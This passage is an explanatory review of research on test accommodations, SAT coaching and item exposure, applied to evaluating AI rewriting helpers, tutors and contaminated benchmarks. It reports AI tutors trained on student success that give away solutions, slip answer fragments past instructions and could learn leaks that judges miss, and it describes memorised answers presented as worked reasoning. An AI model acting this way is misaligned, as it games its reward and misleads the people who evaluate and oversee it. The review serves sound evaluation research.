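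The effects were small. The three gains were about 0.15, 0.09 and less than 0.01 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing such studies. The What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Review of the Report "Accommodations for English Language Learner Students"* (2012) gives 0.20, 0.12 and 0.01 because it divides each gain by the spread of scores within that group. The differential boost for English learners was 0.76 − 0.04 = 0.72 items, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3 items, based on the published standard deviations.

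Whether the three gains differed significantly depended on how Sato and colleagues scored the test. When they counted correct answers, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057). They also used three models from item response theory, which estimate a pupil's ability while taking the difficulty of each item into account. Only the simplest model gave a significant difference. To put both sets of items on one scale, they assumed in all three models that rewording had no effect on the proficient readers, so only the count of correct answers can show whether those pupils gained.

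English learners were 7.19 items behind the proficient readers before the rewording and 6.47 behind after it, so the simpler language closed about a tenth of the gap. It would probably close less on a complete test, because the researchers picked items whose language they could simplify.

Sato and colleagues also checked whether the new items still measured the same mathematics. Among proficient readers, scores on the old and new items correlated about equally with scores on the state mathematics test (0.75 and 0.74 in seventh grade, 0.63 for both in eighth). This offers limited reassurance, because a correlation stays the same if every pupil's score rises by the same amount, and because the rewording hardly affected proficient readers.

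The consistency of the English learners' answers is more relevant. A reliability coefficient, which is higher when pupils who do well on some items also do well on the others, rose from 0.61 to 0.68 for the learners and stayed almost the same for proficient readers, as it should if confusing language had been adding noise to the learners' scores. But answers also become more consistent when pupils guess less, whether because the questions are clearer or because they are easier. If each item had four options, guessing alone would give about 6 correct answers out of 25, not far below the learners' 8.4.

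Noble, Sireci and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Linguistic Simplification of Science Test Items for English Learners*, studied which changes to an item make a difference. They simplified 20 multiple-choice science items and tested 310 English learners and 1,580 other fifth-graders. Each pupil got ten of the items in their original wording and the other ten simplified. Every pupil also got the same six additional items, which let the researchers compare pupils with similar knowledge of science.

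Only three of the 20 simplifications clearly helped the English learners, and these had a negligible effect on the other pupils. All three added pictures to the answer choices. Changing only the language, for example by removing rare words, had no effect.

Pictures can also hint at the answer, though. One item asked which object was probably the most flexible: a ceramic dish, a wooden block, a steel rod or a rubber hose. A drawing shows a learner what "hose" means, but if the hose is coiled, it also shows that a hose bends. The other pupils did not gain, which is some evidence that the pictures did not help in this way, unless most of those pupils already knew the answer.

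In a larger science experiment, simplified wording helped English learners in eighth grade but not in fourth. *Effectiveness and Validity of Accommodations for English Language Learners in Large-Scale Assessments* (Abedi, Courtney and Leon, 2003) compared the simplified wording with the original and with two kinds of glossary. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, fourth-grade English learners averaged 47.4 with the simplified items and 48.2 with the originals. The other fourth-graders averaged 52.5 and 52.7. The difference between the two wordings was not significant for either group.

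Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez (2020), in *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*, combined 26 studies of test accommodations, which are changes to a test or its conditions meant to remove a barrier. English learners gained an average of 0.16 standard deviations across all types of accommodation. The estimate for simplified English alone was about 0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero. They compared English learners with and without accommodations, so their results don't show whether other pupils would also have gained. They warn that an accommodation can raise scores by changing what the test measures.

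Rios and colleagues found that accommodations raised scores by about 0.40 standard deviations less in mathematics and science than in other subjects, mainly reading and history. They had expected smaller gains in mathematics and science because pupils who don't know the material can't answer a question even once they understand it. But language help may also do some of the reading that a reading test is meant to measure.

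Pupils who know the least English seem to gain the most. *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners* (Li and Suen, 2012) found that English proficiency was the only factor that explained differences in gains between studies. According to Rios and colleagues, the low-proficiency learners in that analysis scored 0.57 standard deviations higher with help than without it. Rios and colleagues' own estimate was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

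### When fluent readers also gain

The strict hypothesis often fails. Sireci and colleagues found that all groups of pupils generally scored higher with accommodations, including those who weren't supposed to need them. Extra time was the clearest case. In a 1998 experiment by Abedi, Lord and Hofstetter, simpler language also helped everyone.

Abedi and colleagues treat any change in fluent pupils' scores as a reason to doubt that an accommodation is valid. But the scores may also change because the original item was badly written. A sentence with three nested clauses can confuse native speakers too, and the obvious remedy is to give everyone the clearer version. The National Research Council reports doubts about whether a gain among native speakers should count against plain language for English learners.

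To try to separate these explanations, a tester could sort the items by how hard the original wording was to read. If fluent readers gain only on the hard-to-read items, the rewording probably helped them understand the questions. If they gain just as much on items that were already clear, it probably made the task itself easier.

An accommodation can also pass the strict test when it shouldn't. The council gives the example of a spelling test in which pupils may ask for a dictionary. Suppose the English learners improve and the native speakers don't, perhaps because they already had nearly full marks or didn't bother to use the dictionary. The interaction hypothesis holds, but the test no longer measures spelling.

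Researchers need another measure of the same ability to tell whether the higher scores are accurate. For college admissions tests, they can use later college grades. In a research programme of the 1980s, some applicants with disabilities had up to 12 hours for the SAT, a US admissions test that normally took about three. Those who reported learning disabilities later got lower college grades than their scores predicted, and the shortfall grew with the extra time. Their college grades matched their school grades, which suggests that the extra time had inflated their test scores.

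### Testing rewrites on two kinds of solver

In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, the proficient readers were also much better at mathematics, and there was no separate group of pupils who read well but were weak in mathematics. Such pupils would be the most likely to benefit from a rewording that made the mathematics easier.

A tester who works with models can give two of them the same items in both the original and the clearer wording. One model should have the skill the test measures but read the original wording badly, while the other should read well but lack the skill. Clearer wording should help the first model and do little for the second. If the rewrite leaks results, the second should improve as well, because those results supply what it can't work out.

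Here are two invented cases, with scores in percent:

| Invented case | Solver | Original wording | Rewrite | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First helper | Has the skill, reads badly | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| First helper | Reads well, lacks the skill | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Second helper | Has the skill, reads badly | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Second helper | Reads well, lacks the skill | 10 | 75 | 65 |

The differential boost is 20 − 2 = 18 points for the first helper and 40 − 65 = −25 points for the second. The second helper must be doing much of the solving in its rewrites, because they let a solver without the skill answer three-quarters of the items. A developer who tried both helpers only on the skilled solver would miss this and choose the second, which doubles that solver's score.

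The unskilled solver's own gain matters more for detecting leakage than the difference between the two gains. Suppose a third helper raises the skilled solver's score from 40 to 80 and the unskilled solver's from 10 to 40. The differential boost is 10 points, which passes the weaker standard, but the unskilled solver now gets four times as many items right.

Subtracting one gain from the other doesn't isolate the comprehension gain either, because a leaked step may help a solver that can't do that step a lot and not help one that can. For the second helper, the subtraction would give a comprehension gain of −25 points, even though the skilled solver improved by 40.

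### Finding suitable solvers

Few models lack only reading ability or only the tested skill, so the tester has to measure the two separately before the experiment. For the price item, a reading question could ask whether 48 is the price before or after the changes. A skill question could test the same skill at the same difficulty, in wording the solver is known to handle.

To get the first kind of solver, the tester could take a model that solves problems well in English and give it the same problems in a language that was rare in its training data, where it may do badly. The helper would then rewrite the problems in that same language. For the second kind, the tester could again use a capable model that has to answer without writing out any steps, although shortening a question may also reduce how much the model has to work out at once.

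A single solver can fill both roles if the tester sorts the items instead. The tester puts items the solver fails even in plain wording in one group, and items it fails only in the original wording in another. A helper that clarifies should mainly improve the solver's results on the second group. Some failures will be due to chance, though, and the solver will get some of those items right on a second try without help. The tester should also rerun the original wording and count only the improvement beyond what the rerun gives.

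Floor effects can hide leakage, as with the reader that couldn't divide and so gained nothing from the 0.96 rewrite. The unskilled solver must therefore lack only the step the helper might supply. Ceiling effects can hide a comprehension gain if the skilled solver already gets nearly every item right.

Different starting scores can also produce a differential boost when a rewrite helps both solvers equally. Suppose it multiplies each solver's odds of a correct answer by 2.25. The skilled solver rises from 40 to 60 percent and the other from 10 to 20, so the differential boost is 10 points. The first helper in the table still favors the skilled solver when we compare odds, because it multiplies them by 2.25 for the skilled solver and by only about 1.2 for the other. The second helper multiplies them by 6 for the skilled solver and 27 for the other.

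Weak models tend to read worse and know less than strong ones, so they could gain more from either clarification or leakage. Comparing a weak model with a strong one is therefore not enough to tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues found that some kinds of rewrite helped weaker solvers more, but they did not measure reading and skill separately, so the pattern fits both explanations.

Research on people also leaves it unclear whether rewording clarifies a text or supplies missing knowledge. *On the role of linguistic features for comprehension and learning* (Strohmaier, Ehmke and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 experiments on science, technology, engineering and mathematics texts, with 6,477 learners. Changes to the language had an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and learners who knew little about the subject gained more. Making the texts clearer and more elaborate helped, but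 reducing their complexity had no significant effect. Elaboration can add subject matter as well as explain the wording, so the learners who gained most may have been using information they didn't have before.

The lesson from the admissions tests is easier to apply to models, because a tester can run a solver on as many extra items as needed. Suppose the skilled solver in the invented cases gets 65 percent of parallel items right when it can easily understand the wording. Clearer wording could plausibly raise its score from 40 percent to 60 percent, but a score of 80 percent would be higher than the solver's own skill can explain.

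## Coaching effects and whether the gain lasts without the helper

There is also a long dispute about coaching for the SAT, a test on which extra time seems to have inflated some applicants' scores. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, defines coaching as systematic test preparation that combines content review, practice on sample items and advice on test-taking. A higher score after coaching is as hard to interpret as a higher score with a rewriting helper. Coaching ends before the test begins, so any gain has to last without the coach.

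### Three ways to raise a score

Messick (1981), in *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy*, described three possible effects of coaching. Students might get better at what the test measures, and their scores would rise to match. They might learn how the items work and how to pace themselves, so that their scores reflect their ability more accurately. Or they might learn tricks for picking answers, which would push their scores above their ability. Messick thought these tricks mattered little on professionally made tests.

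The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) describes how three possible effects of coaching would change college admissions. If coaching improves a student's real ability, a college can rightly admit someone it would rightly have rejected before. If it calms an anxious but capable student, the college avoids a wrong rejection. If it only teaches tricks, the college admits someone who will fail. According to the essay, there was almost no research on how often each of these happens.

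A helper can teach too, but because it is present during the test, it can also hand over answers. In the price item, a note that the answer should be a plain number would teach the format, which makes the score a better measure of an ability the solver already had. An explanation of how successive percentage changes combine would teach the skill. This changes the ability itself, so the new score is accurate, but only for a solver that has had the lesson. Telling the solver "The price was 50" would hand over the answer, which changes the score but not the ability.

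Most solvers can use what they learned from a rewrite only while it is in their context, the text they can read as they answer. Answering an item doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. So the gain can last into later items only if the tester leaves the rewrite in the context or trains the solver on it.

### How selection inflated the SAT estimates

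Each section of the SAT is scored from 200 to 800 points, with a standard deviation of about 100. *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference* (Briggs, 2002) reports that coaching companies charged about $800 for 30 to 40 hours of teaching and credited their courses with average gains of 100 to 140 points across the two sections. But students who pay for a course may be more motivated or better prepared than others to begin with. The coaching effect is only the part of the gain that the coaching caused.

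In 1983, DerSimonian and Laird compared the published studies of SAT coaching by method. Studies that compared coached students' gains with national norms found effects four to five times as large as those in studies that matched coached students with similar uncoached ones or assigned the coaching at random. The matched and randomised studies' results were also much more consistent, and showed an effect of about 10 points, which DerSimonian and Laird thought too small to matter in practice.

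Later researchers used large surveys to try to correct for selection. *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) used a nationally representative sample of more than 4,000 test takers, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programmes outside school. Its estimates varied somewhat with the statistical method, but all were far below what the major coaching companies claimed. Briggs used another national survey and estimated that commercial coaching added 3 to 20 points on the verbal section and 10 to 28 on mathematics.

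Briggs also tried the Heckman model, a more ambitious correction that first predicts who will enrol in a course and then uses that prediction to adjust the estimated effect. Small changes to the variables used to predict enrolment changed the result a lot. A correction that depends so much on the analyst's choices is a poor substitute for assigning the coaching at random.

Across the randomised studies that Briggs reviewed, the median effects were 14 points on the verbal section and 12 on mathematics. In the studies without random assignment, students in longer courses gained more, while in the randomised ones the length of the course hardly mattered. Perhaps the students who chose long courses would have improved anyway. But the randomised courses averaged only about 16 hours, against 36 for the others, so they provide little evidence about long courses.

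Pooling many studies doesn't remove such problems. One well-known meta-analysis seemed to show that coaching worked better when it included verbal instruction and item practice. Briggs found that nearly all the courses included both, and that the result depended on a single study of a speed-reading course for university freshmen. A comparison of many helpers could be wrong for the same reason if its result depends on one unusual helper.

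A newer review by Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, covers a much wider range of tests. It combined 28 controlled studies and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. Here the randomised studies gave larger effects than the others (0.36 against 0.15), though the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the earlier SAT results, because the review included only studies with a control group that was comparable at the start, which had already excluded comparisons with national norms.

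Their other results suggest that much of the gain is specific to the test. Courses that drilled students on the test's own content and format raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, while broad teaching of the subject had no measurable effect (−0.04). Four studies checked whether preparing for one test also raised scores on another, such as an IELTS course and a different English placement test. The average gain on the other test was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. With so few studies, a modest transfer is still possible.

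Courses that taught test-taking skills had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for those that didn't. Hao and colleagues warn that such gains may not reflect any improvement in the ability being tested. Messick would have said that some of them, such as those from better pacing, make the scores more accurate. We can't tell which gains do so from their size alone, because a student who used to run out of time and a student who has learned to guess well could both gain 30 points.

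### Assigning rewrites at random

Selection can distort the evaluation of a helper in the same way. Suppose a helper rewrites the 100 items it finds easiest and leaves another 100 unchanged. The solver gets 80 of the rewritten items right and 40 of the others, so rewriting seems to add 40 points. If the solver would have got 78 of the first 100 right as originally worded, the real effect is 2 points. A helper that rewrote only the hardest items could look harmful even if its rewrites raised the solver's score on them.

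Comparing a solver's score on rewritten tasks with its published score on the same benchmark is like comparing coached students with national norms. The published score may come from a different prompt, number of attempts or scoring program. Sarkar and colleagues' comparison with logged replies has the same weakness.

When the solver is a model, the tester can usually avoid these problems by measuring the lift on the same items, with each attempt in a fresh session. Random assignment is necessary when the solver can attempt each item only once, for example because the solver is a person who would remember the question, or because a live product gives each user a single reply.

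To assign rewrites at random, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. The helper writes a rewrite for every item.
2. For each item, a coin toss decides whether the solver gets the rewrite or the original wording.
3. The tester scores every item in the group it was assigned to, even if the rewrite is empty or unusable.

The coin toss has to come after the rewriting so that the helper can't put more effort into the items that will count. The third step stops a helper from raising its average by failing on the difficult items. If the tester dropped those items, the rewritten group would be easier than the group it is compared with.

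In some products, choosing what to rewrite is part of the helper's job. The tester can let the helper choose first, then randomly decide whether to use the original or rewritten version of each chosen item. This gives the effect of rewriting on those items, and multiplying it by their share of the test gives the effect on the whole score.

Random assignment shows that the rewrites caused the gain, but it doesn't show how.

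### Testing the solver again without help

A transfer test gives the solver help on one item, then tests the solver without help on a parallel item, which requires the same skill at the same difficulty. A parallel item for the price problem could be "A gym cuts its fee by 40 percent, then raises the new fee by 40 percent, to 63. What was the original fee?" The answer is 63 divided by 0.84, or 75, and the tempting wrong answer is 63.

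The solver first attempts the shop item, either with the rewrite or in its original wording. That attempt stays in its context while it answers the gym item, and only the gym item counts:

transfer gain = accuracy after a helped first item − accuracy after an unhelped first item.

Any feedback on the first answer should take the same form in both conditions. A third condition, with only the gym item, shows whether seeing a related problem makes a difference by itself.

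We can't safely conclude that a gain came from understanding because it transfers, or from leakage because it doesn't.

| Help with the shop item | Does it do the solver's work? | Likely effect on the gym item |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentences | No | Little or none |
| "The second change is counted on the reduced price" | No | Helps a solver that had misread this |
| "The two changes multiply the price by 0.96" | Partly | Little, and reusing 0.96 gives 65.6 |
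| "The price was 50" | Yes | None |
| A full worked solution | Yes | Helps, because the method is the same |

As with the test adapted from Mayne and colleagues, there is no reason to expect a clarification that concerns only the first item to transfer. The improvement on the shop item is still a comprehension gain, and the gym item may need rewriting too.

A worked solution to the shop item gives away the whole answer, but it can also teach the solver a method that works on the gym item. The solver's score on the shop item then doesn't measure its ability, while its score on the gym item is good evidence of what it can do after the lesson. The transfer test is therefore better for detecting whether the solver learned something than whether the helper leaked the answer.

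A tester can learn more by using two kinds of follow-up item. Suppose the first item is hard partly because of an unfamiliar phrase. One follow-up could use the same phrase but require a different calculation, and another could be worded plainly but require the same calculation. Explaining the phrase should help with the first follow-up, teaching the method should help with the second, and stating the answer should help with neither.

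### What AI tutors give away

Developers of AI tutors face this problem because a tutor is supposed to help students without solving their problems for them. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a student working on code, mathematics and brain teasers, and four stronger models acted as teachers. A teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

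The teachers interrupted in 90 percent of cases, on average after seeing 18 percent of the reasoning. Of the answers that followed an interruption, 25.5 percent changed from wrong to right and 5.4 percent from right to wrong, a net gain of about 20 points on the same problem.

Teo and colleagues then ran a transfer test on 300 pairs of related problems. The student attempted the second problem alone, after seeing its own unassisted work on the first, or after seeing the first with the teacher's help. These are the changes in accuracy compared with attempting the second problem alone:

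| Subject | After unassisted work (points) | After assisted work (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1 | −2 |
| Code | −3 | −4 |
| Brain teasers | +3 | +4 |

The teacher's help made a difference of at most one point, and neither kind of earlier work led to a significant gain. Teo and colleagues suggest that the help was too specific to the first problem. That may be right, but the student model may also be poor at learning from anything in its context. Adding a condition with a correct, fully worked solution to the first problem would check this. If even that didn't help, the test couldn't detect good teaching.

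The coding problems give more direct evidence that the teachers gave away solutions. The student gained 24 points when it had to answer immediately after the message and 17 when it could continue reasoning. In mathematics, the student gained less when it was stopped from reasoning, so those messages must have left it some work to do.

Teo and colleagues also had 50 people act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. The half who saw the reasoning bit by bit, as the models did, revealed the full solution in 5.4 percent of their messages, compared with 14.2 percent for the models. The human figure is only about six messages. The difference in near-complete solutions is more reliable. Averaged over both viewing conditions, about 22 percent of human messages and 48 percent of model messages came close to solving the problem or strongly narrowed the options.

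Rates can be much lower when testers count only exact answers. Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, gave two tutor models the reference answer and asked for hints that didn't reveal it. Across 11 languages, the answer appeared word for word in at most 2.2 percent of problems with the larger tutor and at most 8.3 percent with the smaller one. These percentages include problems that the student solved without a hint, so the rate per hint was higher. Hints that led to a correct answer rarely contained it. However, searching for exact answers could not detect partial leakage.

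### Definitions that include partial leakage

Kadir (2026) defines leakage more broadly in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*. A tutor leaks if, without permission, it reveals the answer or a decisive calculation, or narrows the search so much that the learner no longer has to work out the key step. The 0.96 rewrite clearly reveals a decisive calculation. Ruling out two of four options might narrow the search too much, depending on what the learner still has to do.

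The same text can be acceptable when the tutor is allowed to give a worked solution, which is similar to drawing the line according to what a test measures. Some cases are still hard to judge. When three models judged 599 unfiltered tutor replies, at least two found leakage in 181, and at least one found it in 392.

People can agree on such judgments if they have detailed instructions. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as leaking if it reveals the answer or key steps of the solution. Three annotators labelled 180 tutor replies for this and four other qualities, after four workshops to improve the instructions. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.81 and 1.00 for every quality. The annotators in Sun and colleagues' study agreed far less often about leaks, perhaps because their instructions were less detailed.

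Checking each reply separately can miss a leak that builds up over several sessions. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) describes a student who asks for one step per session, or for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers. That worked solution reveals none of the values in the assigned problem, but it shows the whole method.

One defence keeps a record of every result and method a tutor has shown a student. It blocks a reply if the student could then derive the final answer or more than half of the steps the student hasn't yet demonstrated. In tests with two small tutor models, it cut the success rate of requests for renumbered problems from 58 to 8 percent for one model and from 100 to 18 percent for the other. The students were scripted, so these figures assume that a student can apply a demonstrated method to new numbers.

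The price item shows a weakness in counting steps this way. Its solution has four results: 0.8, 1.2, 0.96 and 50. A reply that states only 0.96 reveals a quarter of them, so the rule would allow it unless the tutor had already shown how to divide. But 0.96 is the decisive step for a solver that thinks the two changes cancel.

### Training a tutor not to leak

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with reinforcement learning and a penalty for bad teaching. The tutor, based on Qwen2.5-7B, talked through mathematics problems with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B. After each dialogue, the student answered the same problem several times with the dialogue still in its context. Judging models also decided whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had taught well. The reward was

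reward = share of correct answers after the dialogue − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0).

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0, the tutor earns its reward only through the student's success, like the helpers trained on a solver's score. The researchers trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's accuracy (points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution (%) |
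|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Training without a penalty tripled the rate of leakage. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered student success by only 5.3 points, so the tutor had often given away solutions when other help would have worked nearly as well. Larger penalties mostly reduced both leakage and student success further, but not steadily, and some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance.

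A simple calculation shows why a penalty can leave some leakage in place. Suppose that revealing the solution always makes the student succeed and that the judges notice it with probability q. Leaking then earns 1 − qλ on average, while an acceptable dialogue earns the student's success rate s. Leaking pays whenever

s < 1 − qλ.

If the judges catch 80 percent of leaks and λ is 1, the right side is 0.2, so the tutor does better by leaking on any problem where honest teaching would leave the student below 20 percent. If λ is 1.5, the right side is negative and the tutor never gains by leaking. But a tutor that learns to leak in ways the judges seldom notice lowers q, which can make leaking worthwhile again.

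With λ at 1.5, the detected leaks can explain only part of the students' gain. The tutor gave away the solution in 5.4 percent of dialogues, so even if the student's accuracy had risen from 0 to 100 percent in all of them, they would account for only 5.4 of the 21.2 points. At least 15.8 points must have come from dialogues in which the judge found no complete solution. For the tutor trained without a penalty, leaks could explain the entire gain.

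Those 15.8 points may still include partial leakage. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that tutors with low penalties used fragments of the answer, such as asking the student for "2+3", even when their instructions forbade such shortcuts. The student also answered the same problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's messages in view. The researchers acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a later test of whether students can transfer what they learned. Giving such a test to students taught by each of the six trained tutors would show whether the tutors that leak less also teach more, or only leave the student with fewer correct answers.

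## Exposed test items and contaminated benchmarks

A helper that writes "the price was 50" may have worked the answer out, or it may remember the item and its answer from its training data. The rewrite and the lift are the same either way, but changing the item reveals the difference. Suppose the shop's second change becomes a rise of 50 percent, with the final price still 48. The changes now multiply the price by 1.2, so the original price was 40. A helper that solves the item will leak 40, while one that relies on memory may leak 50 or no answer. Testers can therefore detect recall by changing or replacing the items, but this won't detect a helper that solves each new item.

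In exam research, preknowledge means knowing an item or its answer in advance. The corresponding problem for models is contamination, where the training data contains test items or answers.

### How exam questions become known

Testing companies reuse questions because good ones are expensive to produce. With paper tests, they limit how often they reuse a set of questions and how often a candidate may retake the test. ETS's *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993) explains that adaptive tests need other methods, because a computer picks each question based on earlier answers and testing can go on all year. One such method, Sympson-Hetter, limits the share of candidates who see any one question. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give a limit of 20 percent as an example.

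A limit makes leaks less likely but doesn't show which questions have leaked. A question that thousands of candidates have seen may still be secret, while a thief may memorise another on the first day and sell it on the second. Liu and colleagues consider both organised theft of this kind and leaks from candidates who post questions online. To simulate how a leak spreads, they use the formula

probability that a candidate knows the answer = 1 − e^(−λ(t − t₀)),

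where t₀ is the day of the leak and λ is how fast it spreads. If λ is 0.1 per day, half the candidates know the answer after a week and three-quarters after two.

Adaptive tests give each question mostly to candidates of matching ability, so the share who get it wrong should stay about the same from day to day. If that share falls significantly, the detection method flags the question and estimates when the leak began.

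Most public benchmarks have no comparable protection. Every item is on the web from the day of release, often with its answer, and a developer who collects web pages for training may pick them all up by accident.

### Correct answers that come too fast

Candidates with preknowledge tend to give correct answers to hard questions unusually quickly. Neither speed nor correctness is suspicious alone, since people who guess are also fast but mostly wrong, and able candidates are often right but need time for hard questions. Van der Linden and Belov (2023), in *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise*, combine the two in a simple count. In outline, the test works like this:

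1. Predict how long each candidate should need for the question, and flag those who were suspiciously fast.
2. Count the correct answers among the flagged candidates.
3. Work out how likely each possible count would be if nobody had known the question. Each candidate has a different chance of being right, so the count follows a compound binomial distribution, like the number of heads from several differently weighted coins.
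4. Treat the question as compromised if the count is too high to be a plausible coincidence.

Suppose five candidates answered a hard question suspiciously fast, and their ability gives them chances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 of getting it right. The expected number of correct answers is the sum of these chances, 1.7. The probability that all five are right is their product, 0.0036, so five correct answers would be strong evidence of a leak. Four or more correct answers would occur about 4.4 percent of the time without a leak, so they would be weak evidence if the company checks hundreds of questions.

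In a set of empirical examples, the test needed no more than 10 candidates who knew a question in advance to have nearly perfect power to detect the leak, when the question was harder and separated strong from weak candidates well. For easier questions that separated them less well, it needed about 20. This makes sense because honest candidates usually get easy questions right, so a few extra correct answers stand out less.

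Other methods try to identify the candidates who cheated, and many need a list of leaked questions. LSAC's *Comparison Study of Item Preknowledge Detectors* tested eight such statistics in simulations, not including van der Linden and Belov's, and varied the type of test, the ability of the candidates who had seen leaked questions and the accuracy of the list. Errors in the list weakened detection the most. Cao (2025), in *Advancing test security*, tried to avoid this problem by using answers and response times to estimate both which questions had leaked and which candidates had cheated. The model did well in simulations where at least 40 percent of the questions had leaked and 20 percent of the candidates knew them, but less well on real data.

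Even a good detector can flag more honest people than cheaters when cheating is rare. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes one that caught 80 percent of cheaters and cleared 97 percent of honest candidates on a test where 15 of the 28 questions had leaked. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 candidates cheat, it would flag 16 of them and about 29 of the 980 honest ones. Maddox and Zumbo (2026) argue that unusual responses should lead to further inquiry rather than automatic flags. That is also sensible for models, whose unusual answers may have causes other than contamination.

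### Reasoning length instead of response time

A model's response time depends partly on its hardware, so it is weak evidence of recall. But many models now reason in writing before they answer, and a tester can count the tokens in that reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that the length of this reasoning reflects how hard a task is. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research that found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between this length and people's average response times on seven kinds of reasoning task. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several mental skills, the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model.

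Question length may explain part of such a correlation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that question length alone correlated with people's response times at 0.67. It therefore removed the effect of length, and still found a clear relationship for GPT-OSS-120B, for example. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general relationship on 50 items built from made-up words, although one model, o4-mini, did reason for longer about the items that took people longer.

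These studies concern difficulty rather than prior exposure. Length could reveal recall only if models reasoned less about items they remembered, and they don't always. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that was given only a few keywords from a problem and still produced the correct answer with a full written solution. The model had evidently memorised the problem, but its answer looked like careful work.

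Removing a model's written reasoning may be more informative than measuring it. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested a version of Qwen-Math that had trained on test items. With full reasoning, the model did about equally well on those items and on clean ones, and the contamination measure fell to roughly 0.5, its level when there is no contamination. The contamination became visible only when the model had to answer immediately. But a correct answer without written steps doesn't prove recall, because the model may have done the calculation internally. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) raises both recall and internal calculation as explanations for such answers to school mathematics problems.

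The closest equivalent to a suspiciously fast answer may come from *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which proposes that a model needs a minimum number of tokens to get each question right. For one question, nearly all responses longer than about 53 tokens were correct, and shorter ones were wrong. If a model gets an item right with far fewer tokens than similar models need, it may have seen the item before. The tester would have to set the minimum using models that had not seen the item.

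Even if recall and short reasoning were perfectly linked, short reasoning would not show whether a rewriting helper had clarified the task or solved it, because a clear rewrite also shortens the solver's reasoning. Suppose the solver uses 200 tokens on the original price item, including 80 to decide what the second 20 percent applies to. The rewrite that lists the quantities makes those 80 unnecessary, and the 0.96 rewrite might save just as many by supplying a result. In both cases the tester would see a correct answer after 120 tokens.

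The helper's own reasoning is a better place to look for signs of recall. If the helper puts the answer to a difficult item into the rewrite after almost no working, it may well have remembered the answer. A lack of working is much weaker evidence of recall for the price item, since many models can multiply 0.8 by 1.2 without writing anything down.

### Auditing a benchmark for contamination

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes training on the test items themselves, which resembles preknowledge, from training on many similar problems, which is closer to coaching. A model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, even if it has never seen that exact problem.

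The most direct audit is to write new items that match the old ones in skill and difficulty. GSM1k did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and some models did worse on the new problems than on the old. Such a drop is easy to interpret if the two sets are equally difficult. The new items also have to stay private, or they will end up in training data too.

**Altered items.** A cheaper audit changes an existing item so that the remembered answer is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, changed one piece of logic in the reference solution to each programming task, then had a model write a matching task description. Their index multiplies two numbers:

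index = similarity of the new answers to the old solutions × relative drop in accuracy.

If a model solves 60 percent of the original tasks and 45 percent of the altered ones, the relative drop is 1 − 45/60, or 0.25. Multiplying this by an average similarity of 0.8 gives an index of 0.20. On the simpler of two benchmarks, the index fell from 0.07 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to zero for the largest.

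Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that a high index doesn't prove that a model trained on the tasks. They found that training a model on reference solutions could substantially raise its index on tasks left out of that training. A model with a high index may therefore have applied familiar patterns too rigidly without having memorised those particular tasks.

**Memorised order and wording.** Older audits look for traces of the published text. One compares the probability a model gives the items in their published order with the probability it gives them in shuffled orders. If the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles, the result would occur by chance only 1 time in 100. The test can show that a model trained on the published file, but not that it saw the questions one at a time on different websites.

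Another audit hides part of a test item and asks the model to fill it in. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 restored missing parts of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 57 percent accuracy. A good model can guess some missing text from the rest of the item, so that figure needs to be compared with the model's accuracy on new items.

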